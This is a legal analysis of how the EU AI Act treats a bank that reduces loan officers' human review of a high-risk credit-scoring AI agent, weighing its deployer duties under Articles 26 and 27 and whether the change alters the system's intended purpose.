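# Deployers who loosen human oversight of high-risk AI: their position under the EU AI Act

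## The roles, duties and dates behind the question

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists the law's four levels of risk, from banned practices down to systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk systems, the level just below banned practices, are legal but must first meet a list of requirements. One requirement is human oversight, which means people must be able to follow what the system does, make sense of its output, and overrule or stop it.

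The company that builds a high-risk AI system has to design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system has to follow the builder's instructions and assign people to do the overseeing. Oversight takes staff time, so an organisation that bought the system to save staff time has a reason to cut back on it. If it provides less oversight than the builder planned, it may breach its own duties. It may also have changed the purpose the system serves, or even have taken on the builder's obligations.

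A deployer can loosen human oversight by disabling a measure, which means removing it or switching it off. It can also thin a measure by keeping it in name but giving it fewer people, less time, less authority or fewer cases. Thinning is harder to spot than disabling and probably more tempting, since the deployer can still point to a person who signs off.

### Provider and deployer

Under Article 3(3) of the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. A "deployer", under Article 3(4), is a person or body using an AI system under its authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows both definitions in the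 text as amended in July 2026.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps using tools, with limited human input. If a bank licenses one from a software vendor to assess consumers' loan applications, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan officers who work with the agent are neither, because they use it under the bank's authority.

A company's role depends on its relation to the particular system, not on what kind of company it is. If the bank had built the agent itself and put it to work under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" in Article 3(11) includes supply for one's own use. Under Article 25, a deployer can also become the provider of a system after buying it, for instance by making a "substantial modification" to it.

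### High risk and intended purpose

Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product legislation listed in Annex I requires a check by a third party. Medical devices are a typical case. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III under eight areas, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Point 5(b) of that list covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

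The bank's agent falls under point 5(b). Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare for someone else's assessment. The agent doesn't qualify, even if a loan officer checks every refusal, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles natural persons, and automated scoring of a person's finances is profiling as EU data protection law defines it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also address lending. According to William Fry's *High-Risk AI In Financial Services* (2026), an Irish law firm's note on that draft, credit scoring models in consumer lending and mortgage origination count as high-risk whether the lender runs its own or gets one from a third party.

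The word "intended" in point 5(b) refers to a defined term. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends it, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies that use in the instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The vendor therefore sets the intended purpose, and a claim in a sales brochure counts towards it. The bank's private plans for the agent do not change it.

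William Fry notes that the provider's stated purpose is the primary basis for deciding whether a system is high-risk. Under Article 9, the provider must also analyse the risks of using the system for its intended purpose and test it against thresholds that suit that purpose. The risk analysis must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

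### From design to use

For a system like the bank's agent, the provider's duties and the deployer's follow one another in time.

1. **Design.** The vendor works out the risks, decides what human oversight the agent needs, and builds or plans it. Its technical documentation has to include an assessment of the oversight measures needed (Annex IV, point 2(e)).
2. **Assessment.** Before the sale the vendor carries out a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the high-risk requirements.
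3. **Sale.** The vendor supplies the agent together with its instructions for use, which inform the deployer of the system's intended purpose and proper use.
4. **Use.** The bank runs the agent on real applicants. From here on it has duties of its own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out: in brief, to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates.

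For every area listed in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43(2) prescribes a conformity assessment by internal control, which the provider carries out itself without an outside inspector. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design and development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation. The provider then draws up a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

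So the vendor declares its agent compliant before any customer has used it, relying partly on oversight that nobody has yet carried out. The documents describe a loan officer who reads the file, but the vendor can only write down its assumption that the bank will employ enough such officers and give them time to read.

Article 13(3) requires the instructions for use to cover at least the intended purpose, the accuracy a deployer can expect, known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, any changes to the system that the provider had already determined at the time of the initial conformity assessment (point (c)), and the human oversight measures (point (d)). A bank should therefore find there how much supervision the provider counted on and which adjustments it planned for. If the instructions are vague on either point, many of the legal consequences become harder to settle.

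### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed it without rewording it, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. For a refused borrower, the relevant risk would usually be to a fundamental right, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

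Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. A tool that shows a loan officer a score therefore calls for different measures from an agent that can send the refusal letter by itself, even if both use the same model.

The same paragraph divides oversight measures into two types, and a provider may rely on either or on both:

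- Built-in oversight measures, in point (a), are those that the provider identifies and, where technically feasible, builds into the system before the sale. An approval step that holds back each refusal until an officer releases it is one example, and a stop button is another.
- Deployer-side oversight measures, in point (b), are those that the provider identifies before the sale but leaves to the deployer to carry out. A rule that a loan officer must review every refusal belongs here.

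The two often work together. The approval step ensures that no refusal goes out until somebody approves it, but the vendor needs the bank to ensure that this person reads the file.

Paragraph 4 turns to the people who do the overseeing. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
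- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 specifies a number of people. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. Article 14 has no comparable rule for credit and sets no minimum time per file or minimum share of cases, so any figure for the bank has to come from the vendor's judgment of what the agent needs.

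Under Article 14(1), high-risk systems "shall be designed and developed" in a certain way, but the paragraph does not name who must ensure this. Article 16(a) places that duty on providers, who must ensure that their systems comply with Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Article 14. Article 14 is therefore a product design rule that binds the vendor. It obliges the vendor to identify the oversight measures for the deployer to take, but the bank's obligation to carry them out has to come from another provision. This also explains why paragraph 4 requires that overseers be *enabled* to understand, override and halt the system. Whether they actually do so depends on the deployer, whose duties are in Article 26.

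This division produces the difficulty because the standard in Article 14 applies while the bank is using the system, but the vendor must meet it, mostly at the design stage.

### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the EU postponed both dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

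The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, apart from the Commission's duty to issue guidelines on classification. The provider's duties under Articles 14 and 16, the rule in Article 25 on becoming a provider, and the deployer's duties under Article 26 therefore start together for any given type of system. In recital 40 of the Omnibus, the legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards, common specifications and guidance, and to the slow establishment of national authorities. Cooley (2026), another law firm, treats the missing standards as the main reason, because companies would have had to demonstrate compliance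 without finished benchmarks. Other parts of the Act kept their dates, and the bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that buys early may therefore have different duties from one that buys late. For simplicity, suppose that the vendor first sells its credit agent after 2 December 2027, so that the duties apply to both companies from the first day.

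### The bank and its four changes

The agent collects an applicant's records, assesses creditworthiness and proposes a decision. When it proposes a refusal, the software holds the case in an approval step. The vendor's instructions for use require a loan officer to review every proposed refusal at that step before it takes effect. Each review takes about three minutes, so the bank's 10,000 proposed refusals a month require about 500 hours of review, the work of roughly three full-time officers.

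After some months the bank finds this expensive and considers four changes.

| | What the bank would do | Refusals reviewed per month | Officers' time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Follow the instructions | 10,000 | 500 hours |
| A | Keep reviewing every case, but faster | 10,000 | 150 hours |
| B | Use the vendor's own setting to review 1 case in 20 | 500 | 25 hours |
| C | Remove the approval step with its own code | Depends on what replaces it | Depends on what replaces it |
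| D | Let the agent's refusals take effect with no human review | 0 | 0 |

Change A cuts the time an officer has for each file from three minutes to 54 seconds. The software stays the same, and an officer still opens each file and clicks. Someone looking only at the approval log might not notice the change, since every refusal would still carry an officer's name.

Under Change B, the officers keep their three minutes per case but review only 500 cases, and the other 9,500 refusals go out without their review. The bank needs no programming for this, because the vendor supplied an autonomy setting, which lets the deployer choose which of the agent's actions need human approval. A setting that allows review of only 1 case in 20 is in tension with instructions that require review of every case. We can't tell from the setting alone whether the vendor included it in its conformity assessment, or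 whether it meant the setting for some other use of the agent, such as low-risk approvals.

In change C, the bank's engineers alter the product by writing code that removes the approval step, a built-in measure that the vendor never offered to switch off. In change D, a refusal proposed by the agent takes effect without any loan officer having looked at it, whatever the technical means. Both changes occur if the bank's code removes the approval step and no officer reviews the refusals. If the bank leaves the step in place but has a script release every case automatically, only D occurs. If it removes the step but has its officers review all 10,000 refusals in the bank's own system, only C occurs.

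## Whether loosening oversight breaches the deployer's own duties

All four of the bank's changes fall under Article 26, which lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. Breaches of these duties can be fined under Article 99. The bank can't escape the duties by changing how much its officers take part, because human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft classification guidelines. The recent amendments don't help the bank either, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed Article 26 without changing its wording.

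### How the vendor's instructions bind the bank

Article 14 binds the vendor, and nothing in Article 26 orders the bank to comply with it. The oversight requirements reach the bank through the instructions for use:

1. Under Article 14(3), the vendor identifies the oversight measures, both those it builds in and those it leaves to the bank.
2. Under Article 13(3)(d), the vendor must write "the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14" into the instructions. These include technical measures that help the bank's staff interpret the agent's output.
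3. Under Article 26(1), the bank must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it uses the agent in accordance with those instructions.

The vendor's design decision thus becomes a legal duty for its customer, and that duty can differ between products. If a competing vendor's instructions called for review only of refusals close to the cut-off score, a bank using that vendor's agent would have to review far fewer files for the same kind of loan.

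Article 13(3)(d) covers both built-in and deployer-side measures, so the instructions must describe the approval step and the officer's review. The bank can therefore depart from the instructions by removing the step or by stopping the review.

Article 26(1) requires the bank to take suitable measures to follow the instructions for use, but not to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. If one officer releases a batch of refusals unread, against the bank's rules and despite its spot checks, the bank may still have complied. But if management decides to stop the reviews, the bank no longer has any measure for following the instructions on reviews.

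### How far the freedom to organise resources goes

The bank's best defence is Article 26(3), which leaves a deployer the "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" so that it can carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The bank could argue that loan officers are a resource, so it may decide how many refusals they review. It could add that the duty in Article 26(1) to follow the instructions applies "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6" and is therefore subject to this freedom.

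Article 26(3) leaves a bank free to organise its own staff and activities to implement the oversight measures the vendor has indicated, but that freedom does not extend to dropping a measure. The bank can decide which officers do the reviews, in what shifts, whether they work in the branches or in a central team, and in what order they take the files. Even if the vendor's instructions prescribed a shift pattern, the bank could probably choose another one that got the same reviews done.

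Quantities are harder to classify. The more the vendor specifies, the less Article 26(3) leaves to the bank. Where the instructions require review of every refusal, the number of cases is part of the oversight measure, and a bank that reviews 1 in 20 is not carrying it out. If they said only that "loan officers should review refusals", the bank could plausibly treat sampling as a matter of organisation. The same is true of the time spent on each file, which the instructions do not mention.

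### Whether the bank has to implement the measures at all

In *Regulating AI Agents*, a law article on how the Act applies to agents, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that deployers have much of a duty to maintain oversight. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but find that this obligation "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as passive observation, plus suspension when risks arise. On their reading, the only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent people to it, under Article 26(2). They conclude that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to achieve it, but that deployers need not carry it out. They find such light duties hard to justify, because deployers are closest to what the system actually does.

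This conclusion goes too far for a precise instruction such as the bank's. Article 26(1) covers the instructions as a whole and makes no exception for those on oversight. It would be odd if the bank had to follow the vendor's instructions on maintenance, which Article 13(3)(e) also requires, but could ignore those on human review. Article 26(3) would also make little sense if implementing the oversight measures were optional, since it gives deployers room to organise how they do so. Gardhouse and colleagues cite Article 26(3) when discussing oversight, but only to support the competence requirement. The European Commission, in a summary without legal force, likewise says deployers must use these systems according to the instructions and with competent human oversight.

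Their doubt is more convincing when the instructions are loosely worded. Article 3(15) defines instructions for use as "information", which a vendor can provide without requiring anything. If the document states that "the system supports case-by-case review", a bank that never uses the feature has not clearly disobeyed an instruction. The doubt is also reasonable for elaborate arrangements, because a general duty to use a product as instructed is a weak basis for requiring a bank to set up a new department to monitor every step an agent takes.

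### What remains when the instructions are vague or lax

A vendor has a commercial reason to ask for little oversight, because an agent that needs 25 hours of review a month is easier to sell than one that needs 500. For credit scoring, the vendor also assesses its own compliance. Its instructions might be vague, such as "ensure appropriate human oversight", or lax, such as "the deployer may review a sample of its choosing".

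Article 13(2) requires the vendor's instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks. A vendor that falls short breaches its own duties under Article 16(a), but a bank that faithfully follows the vendor's lax instruction still complies with Article 26(1), no matter how little its officers read.

The main remaining duty is in Article 26(2), which requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", whatever the vendor wrote. The words "authority" and "support" matter most, because they concern what the bank gives its officers as well as whom it picks.

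Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to give these words content. Their starting point is that oversight exists to reduce risk, and they argue that a person can do this only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it.
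- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which is difficult if the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues read Article 26(2) as requiring causal power and epistemic access, and find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions. At the bank, causal power means that when an officer reverses a refusal, the reversal takes effect. They warn against "pseudo-options", where people only seem to have influence, for example because their actions are ignored by default. An officer would be in that position if a manager routinely undid the officer's reversals. Epistemic access means that the officer sees the applicant's file and has time to understand it. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds to react may be too little.

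This reading makes Article 26(2) more than a rule about qualifications, but it remains a scholarly proposal that predates the Act's final adoption. The Act does not define "support", and no court has yet had to decide what it means. It is natural to infer that support includes time, since training is of little use to an officer who has no time to read the file.

Even on this reading, Article 26(2) has a large gap, because it sets no number of cases to be reviewed and does not require review before the decision. Suppose the bank's instructions did not cover individual review, and the bank assigned one well-trained supervisor to watch refusal rates on a dashboard, with the power to halt the agent. The bank could argue that it had assigned human oversight to a competent person with authority. The supervisor might notice a sudden jump in refusals but would not know which applicants the agent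 had wrongly turned down. The article's wording alone does not rule out this arrangement, though Sterz and colleagues' test gives some reason to reject it if the relevant risk is a wrongful refusal in an individual case. Gardhouse and colleagues are therefore right that the minimum is low, but the requirements of "authority" and "support" make it higher than their account suggests.

They also cite Article 4, the general duty to promote AI literacy among staff, in support. The European Union softened that duty in the Omnibus, so deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stricter wording of Article 26(2) still applies to the people who oversee a high-risk system, so the bank can't use the new Article 4 to excuse an untrained officer.

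### Monitoring, suspending and keeping logs

Article 26(5) requires the bank to monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use", so vague instructions weaken this duty too. But under the same paragraph, if the bank has reason to consider that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

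Suppose the instructions did allow review of 1 refusal in 20. The officers check 500 refusals in a month and find 25 wrong, mostly for applicants of one ethnic origin. If the sample is random, the agent has probably made about 475 similar errors among the 9,500 refusals that nobody read. The bank would have good reason to think there was a risk of discrimination, and could not carry on merely because the vendor permitted sampling.

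The duty to suspend is worded to cover risks from use in accordance with the instructions, so it does not literally apply to a bank that caused the risk by departing from them. Such a bank would usually be in breach of Article 26(1) already. The duty to report serious incidents has no such limit. Under Article 3(49)(c), a serious incident includes an infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, which could cover discriminatory refusals. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A bank that reviews fewer files will notice fewer of the risks and incidents that trigger these two duties.

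Under a special rule, financial institutions subject to EU requirements on internal governance fulfil the monitoring obligation by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. The rule refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so the better reading is that the duties to inform and suspend still apply. It also does not extend to paragraphs 1 and 2, so a bank that complies with those governance rules must still follow the instructions on oversight and assign suitable people.

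Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. These logs may be the best evidence of how much oversight took place. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 12 requires only that logging capture events relevant to certain aims, such as monitoring by the deployer. It does not specifically require a credit system to record who reviewed a refusal or for how long. The 54-second reviews under change A will show up if the bank's agent records when an officer opens and releases each case, but they may not if it records only the release.

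### Where the Act itself fixes a human check

For a few biometric uses, the legislators set the amount of human checking themselves instead of leaving it to the provider. One example is the two-person rule for remote biometric identification in Article 14(5). Its exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so a police force can't waive the second person's check just because it is inconvenient.

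Article 14(5) is still a requirement for the provider's measures, and it applies to the deployer mainly through the instructions. Unlike the other oversight requirements, it gives the provider no discretion to ask for less. Article 12(3) also requires the logs to identify the people who verified the results, which makes a missing second check easier to prove.

Article 26(10) directly binds deployers of "post-remote" biometric identification systems, such as those that search recorded footage for a face. To use one in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, the deployer must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The request goes to a judicial authority, or to an administrative one whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. The deployer needs no authorisation to identify a possible suspect for the first time, as long as it relies on objective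 facts that can be checked and that relate directly to the offence. If the authority refuses, the deployer must stop the use at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

The same paragraph bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision based solely on the system's output if it has an adverse legal effect on a person. A police force can't avoid this by buying a system with laxer instructions, and the bar still applies where national law has set aside the two-person check. The Act has no equivalent bar for credit decisions. This difference partly supports Gardhouse and colleagues, because it shows the legislators could write a fixed human check into the Act when they wanted one.

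### When the bank must update its impact assessment

Article 27 requires the bank to assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private entities providing public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, employment systems do not by themselves trigger the duty, so a private employer that reduces its human review of rejected job applicants may have no assessment to update.

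The assessment must describe, among other things, the process in which the bank will use the agent, the specific risks of harm to the people affected, and the implementation of human oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". Under Article 27(2), a deployer that considers any of the listed elements to have changed or to be out of date must take the necessary steps to update the information. A new oversight arrangement changes one of those elements. The word "considers" leaves the judgment to the deployer, but a bank that has decided to cut its reviews can hardly claim to be unaware of the change.

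Updating the assessment does not authorise the change. A bank that reviews 1 refusal in 20, contrary to its instructions, would have to record that it no longer implements the measure as instructed, or leave in place a description it knows to be wrong.

Deployers send the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, presents a draft form for this purpose, which deployers will have to use once it is final. Article 27 does not make clear whether an update requires a second notification. The Commission is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027, so banks can still raise the question. Under the Omnibus, banks may cross-refer to their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it.

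Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the assessment as one-off or periodic, which suits agents poorly because their behaviour may change between assessments. A management decision to cut reviews is a clear event that can trigger the duty to update the assessment. Their criticism applies better when reviews shrink gradually. If officers go from spending three minutes per file to 54 seconds over a year, without anyone deciding on it, the bank may never consider that something has changed.

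### Which of the four changes breach the duties

Under these duties, the answers for the bank's four changes are as follows. They assume the mildest form of Change C, in which officers still review every refusal in the bank's own system.

| Change | Following the instructions, Article 26(1) | Suitable overseers, Article 26(2) | Updating the assessment, Article 27(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every case, but in 54 seconds | Breach if the check no longer amounts to a review | Breach if officers lack the time to judge a file | Depends on what the assessment describes and whether the risks have grown |
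| B: 1 case in 20 | Breach, unless the instructions allow the setting for refusals | Probably no breach | Required |
| C: approval step removed | Breach, even though the review continues | Probably no breach | Required |
| D: no human review | Breach | Breach, unless a suitable person oversees the agent in another way | Required |

Change D is the clearest breach of Article 26(1), because the instructions require a loan officer to review every proposed refusal before it takes effect, and no officer does. A script that releases each case automatically does not meet this requirement, since no case waits for a person's decision. The bank might still satisfy Article 26(2) through a supervisor with real power to intervene, but this would not cure the breach of Article 26(1).

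With change B, the vendor's setting is not a defence by itself, because the instructions require review of every refusal and the vendor may have meant the setting for other uses. The bank would have a better argument if the text beside the setting recommended sampling for experienced users. Article 13(2) allows digital instructions, so on-screen guidance may form part of them, and the vendor would then have given contradictory instructions. A careful bank would ask the vendor to clarify the instructions in writing before using the setting.

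Change C breaches the instructions even in its mildest form, because they require the review to take place at the vendor's approval step. Article 26(3) is of limited help to the bank, since that step is part of the vendor's product and not one of the bank's own resources. The breach looks less serious than the one in change D because every applicant still gets a review. But the agent's logs may no longer show these reviews, so the bank would need its own records to prove they took place.

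Change A is the hardest to judge. The instructions set no minimum time, officers still open every file, and Article 26(3) lets the bank organise their work. The answer depends on whether an officer can understand a case and disagree with the agent in 54 seconds. Suppose officers used to reverse 400 of the 10,000 refusals each month and now reverse 80, although neither the agent nor the applicants have changed. That would suggest that officers no longer have time to find the errors, and the bank would struggle to show that it gives them the necessary support. If the bank had instead redesigned the case file so that the decisive facts fit on one screen, and reversals stayed near 400, the faster review would probably be lawful.

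## Whether loosening oversight changes the intended purpose

A bank breaches Article 26(1) of the AI Act if it stops having loan officers review an AI system's refusals when the vendor's instructions require that review. If this also changes the system's intended purpose, the bank can become its provider and take on the vendor's obligations. Whether ending the review changes the intended purpose depends on a few words in the Act's definition of that term, and no court has yet applied them to human review.

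### The parts of the definition

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions (European Commission, *Article 3*). The bank's agent is intended to assess consumers' creditworthiness and propose a decision. The context might be the consumer lending department of a licensed bank. The conditions could include the records the agent needs, the countries where the vendor tested it, and the rule that a loan officer reviews every proposed refusal. The disagreement is about whether that review rule is part of the intended purpose.

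The vendor's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation all count towards the intended purpose, but they can contradict one another. In its draft classification guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission asks providers to describe the envisaged use unambiguously and to state any limits consistently across all materials. A provider can't keep its product out of the high-risk category with a clause in the terms of service if its examples or marketing promote high-risk uses. In *AI Act Update*, a law firm's note on the draft, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues advise companies to set rules for what their marketing and technical teams write, so that a brochure doesn't inadvertently make a system high-risk.

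The same principle could help the bank. Suppose the vendor's brochure advertises refusals in seconds with no staff involved, but its instructions require a review of every refusal. The bank could argue that unreviewed refusals were always part of the intended purpose. It would still be breaching the instructions, but it would have a reasonable defence against the claim that it had changed the system's intended purpose.

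The draft guidelines are useful here but carry limited weight. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its AI Act help site, describes them as a draft open for comments until 23 July 2026 and awaiting formal adoption. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also cover only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on when a deployer becomes a provider under Article 25.

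### Whether a required review is part of the purpose

On a broad reading of Article 3(12), a review that the provider requires is a condition of use and therefore part of the intended purpose, so a bank that drops the review changes that purpose. The words "conditions of use" must cover something, and they plainly cover a rule that an officer reads every refusal before it takes effect. This reading also has practical support, because the provider declared its agent compliant on the assumption that officers would catch some of its errors, and it never assessed an agent whose refusals go out unread.

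On a narrow reading, the intended purpose is only the system's task, which in the bank's case is assessing consumers who apply for loans, and the officer's review is a safeguard around that task. A bank that drops the review uses the agent contrary to the instructions, which Article 26 already covers.

Some of the Act's wording favours the narrow reading. Article 3(15) describes instructions for use as information on a system's "intended purpose and proper use", which suggests that the two are different, and Article 13(3) lists the intended purpose and the human oversight measures in separate points. Neither provision is conclusive, because items in a legal list often overlap.

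Both sides can quote the European Commission's draft guidelines. In discussing whether a vendor can take its product out of Annex III by adding a human, the Commission writes that human involvement "cannot change the purpose and area" in which a provider intends a system to be used. This sounds like the narrow reading, but it doesn't settle whether an agent without a loan officer still serves the more detailed purpose for which the vendor assessed it. In the next paragraph, the Commission links a system's tasks to its intended purpose, "including its context and the conditions of use", and infers that the type and degree of human involvement may sometimes matter, which is closer to the broad reading.

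*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives slight support to the narrow reading. It lists modified human oversight arrangements among the changes that may affect a system's compliance, but does not mention them in its discussion of changed purposes. This is weak evidence, because the paper does not argue the point and the series it belongs to had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

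### Misuse without a new purpose

The broad reading does not account for the Act's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(13) treats such misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, so a deployer must be able to use a system outside its purpose without giving it a new one. If every departure created a new purpose, every use would fit the system's current purpose, and misuse could never occur.

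So even if the officer's review is part of the intended purpose, a bank that drops the review may be misusing the agent rather than changing its purpose. Cutting staff time to save money is highly foreseeable, so the vendor should consider it in its risk analysis under Article 9 and could make the approval step hard to bypass.

Article 3(13) defines misuse by reference to "human behaviour" in general, which includes managers' decisions as well as individual lapses, such as an officer releasing a batch of refusals unread. A defender of the broad reading could argue that only the lapses are misuse, and that a standing decision by management sets a new purpose. That distinction is sensible, but it isn't in the definition.

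The narrow reading also fits poorly with Article 3(13), which defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not in accordance with the intended purpose. If the purpose is only to assess creditworthiness, a bank that drops the review is still using the agent for its intended purpose. The vendor could then leave the most predictable way customers will depart from its instructions out of its analysis of foreseeable misuse. It might still have to treat the missing review as a foreseeable risk of ordinary use, but the words "conditions of use" would add almost nothing to the definition of intended purpose.

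### What would follow from the broad reading

Instructions for use can contain dozens of conditions on matters such as input data, hardware and maintenance. If each condition is part of the intended purpose and each departure changes that purpose, a bank changes the agent's intended purpose by servicing it every five weeks instead of every four.

The mildest form of change C leads to a similarly odd result. Officers still review every refusal, but no longer at the vendor's approval step. The bank has dropped a condition, but the agent does the same work as before, so it is hard to see what the new purpose would be.

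The broad reading would also blur the line between Article 26 and Article 25. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions, which makes sense only if those who fail to do so usually remain deployers. Vendors might also exploit a rule that treated breaches of the instructions as changes of purpose. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider is no longer considered the provider of a specific system once someone else has taken over that role. A vendor could therefore fill its instructions with conditions and stop being the provider of a system when a customer breached one.

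Courts could limit the broad reading to important conditions only by inventing a test of importance, because Article 3(12) contains none. Human review of loan refusals would surely count as an important condition.

The most workable reading, which draws on both sides, is that a required review is a condition of use. A bank that drops the review therefore no longer uses the agent in accordance with its intended purpose. But the bank changes that purpose only if it gives the agent a different job, for example by using it for another kind of decision, on another group of people, or in another role in the decision.

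Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is not high-risk if its provider intends it only to assess companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets and other business data, because point 5(b) covers only natural persons. A bank that began using this system for a different job, scoring consumers, would change its purpose and make it high-risk. Article 25(1)(c) covers this situation by making a deployer the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

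The boundary is less clear when a change stays within a single use listed in Annex III. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that uses a tool to rank job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, it moves into a separate listed use, and CERRE assumes such a shift is substantial. If the retailer only extends the tool from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies, CERRE finds the answer ambiguous and asks for official guidance on the threshold.

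### When the agent decides instead of recommending

Of the bank's changes, Change D is the most likely to change the intended purpose, because it may give the agent a different role. The agent only recommends while officers review refusals and make the decision, but it becomes the decision-maker once refusals take effect without human review, even if its code is unchanged.

The difference between recommending and deciding has some basis in the Act's wording, since Article 3(1) lists recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output. It also matters to applicants, because if officers used to reverse 400 refusals a month, the bank would now turn those people away. A vendor that describes its agent throughout as a tool for loan officers has not assessed it as a replacement for them.

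However, the agent assesses consumers' creditworthiness both before and after the change, so it stays within the same listed use. Whether it recommends or decides matters little for classification. Simon and colleagues point out that, under the draft, software that scores job candidates' CVs is high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final decision. The European Commission also writes that a system intended to produce a specific recommendation on a case "plays a decisive role" in the assessment or decision. If the agent already played a decisive role when it recommended refusals, letting it decide alone is a smaller change than it first appears.

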